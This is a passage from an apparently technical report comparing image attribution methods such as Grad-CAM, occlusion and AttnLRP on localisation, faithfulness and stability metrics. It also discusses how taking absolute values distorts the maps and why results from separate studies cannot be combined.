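| Highest value inside the box (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −0.001 | −0.009 | 0.001 |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.013 | −0.025 | 0.079 |
| Change in the map after small changes to the image (lower is better) | 1.939 | 0.926 | 0.995 |

Grad-CAM located objects best, occlusion had the highest faithfulness estimate and AttnLRP had the most stable maps. Most of these results are weak evidence that one method is better than the others. The pointing game has the problems described above. The faithfulness correlations are indistinguishable from noise, and the estimates did not differ clearly between methods after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Grad-CAM's poor stability may come from a few extreme images, since its median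 change was at most 0.9 on every network in a second run with 100 images.

The researchers also converted all maps to absolute values before scoring them, which makes strong evidence against a class look like strong evidence for it. This removes information from AttnLRP and occlusion maps but not from Grad-CAM maps, which have no negative values. In the small classifier, the same step would change PDA's value for pixel 4 from −0.50 to 0.50 and rank it above pixel 3, although pixel 4 is evidence against class A.

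There is no such comparison for the other seven networks. AttnLRP has no specific rules for their types of attention, and the version of LRP in Captum, a software library for attribution methods, did not run on any of the eight networks.

Combining results from different studies would not reliably fill the gap. LRP beat gradient maps in the test by Samek and colleagues, and BiCAM beat an LRP adaptation in the test by Su and Luo, but the studies used different networks, propagation rules, patch sizes and fills. Changing the fill alone reversed the order on the wafer maps. The two results therefore do not establish where PDA, CAM or even another LRP rule would rank on a third network.
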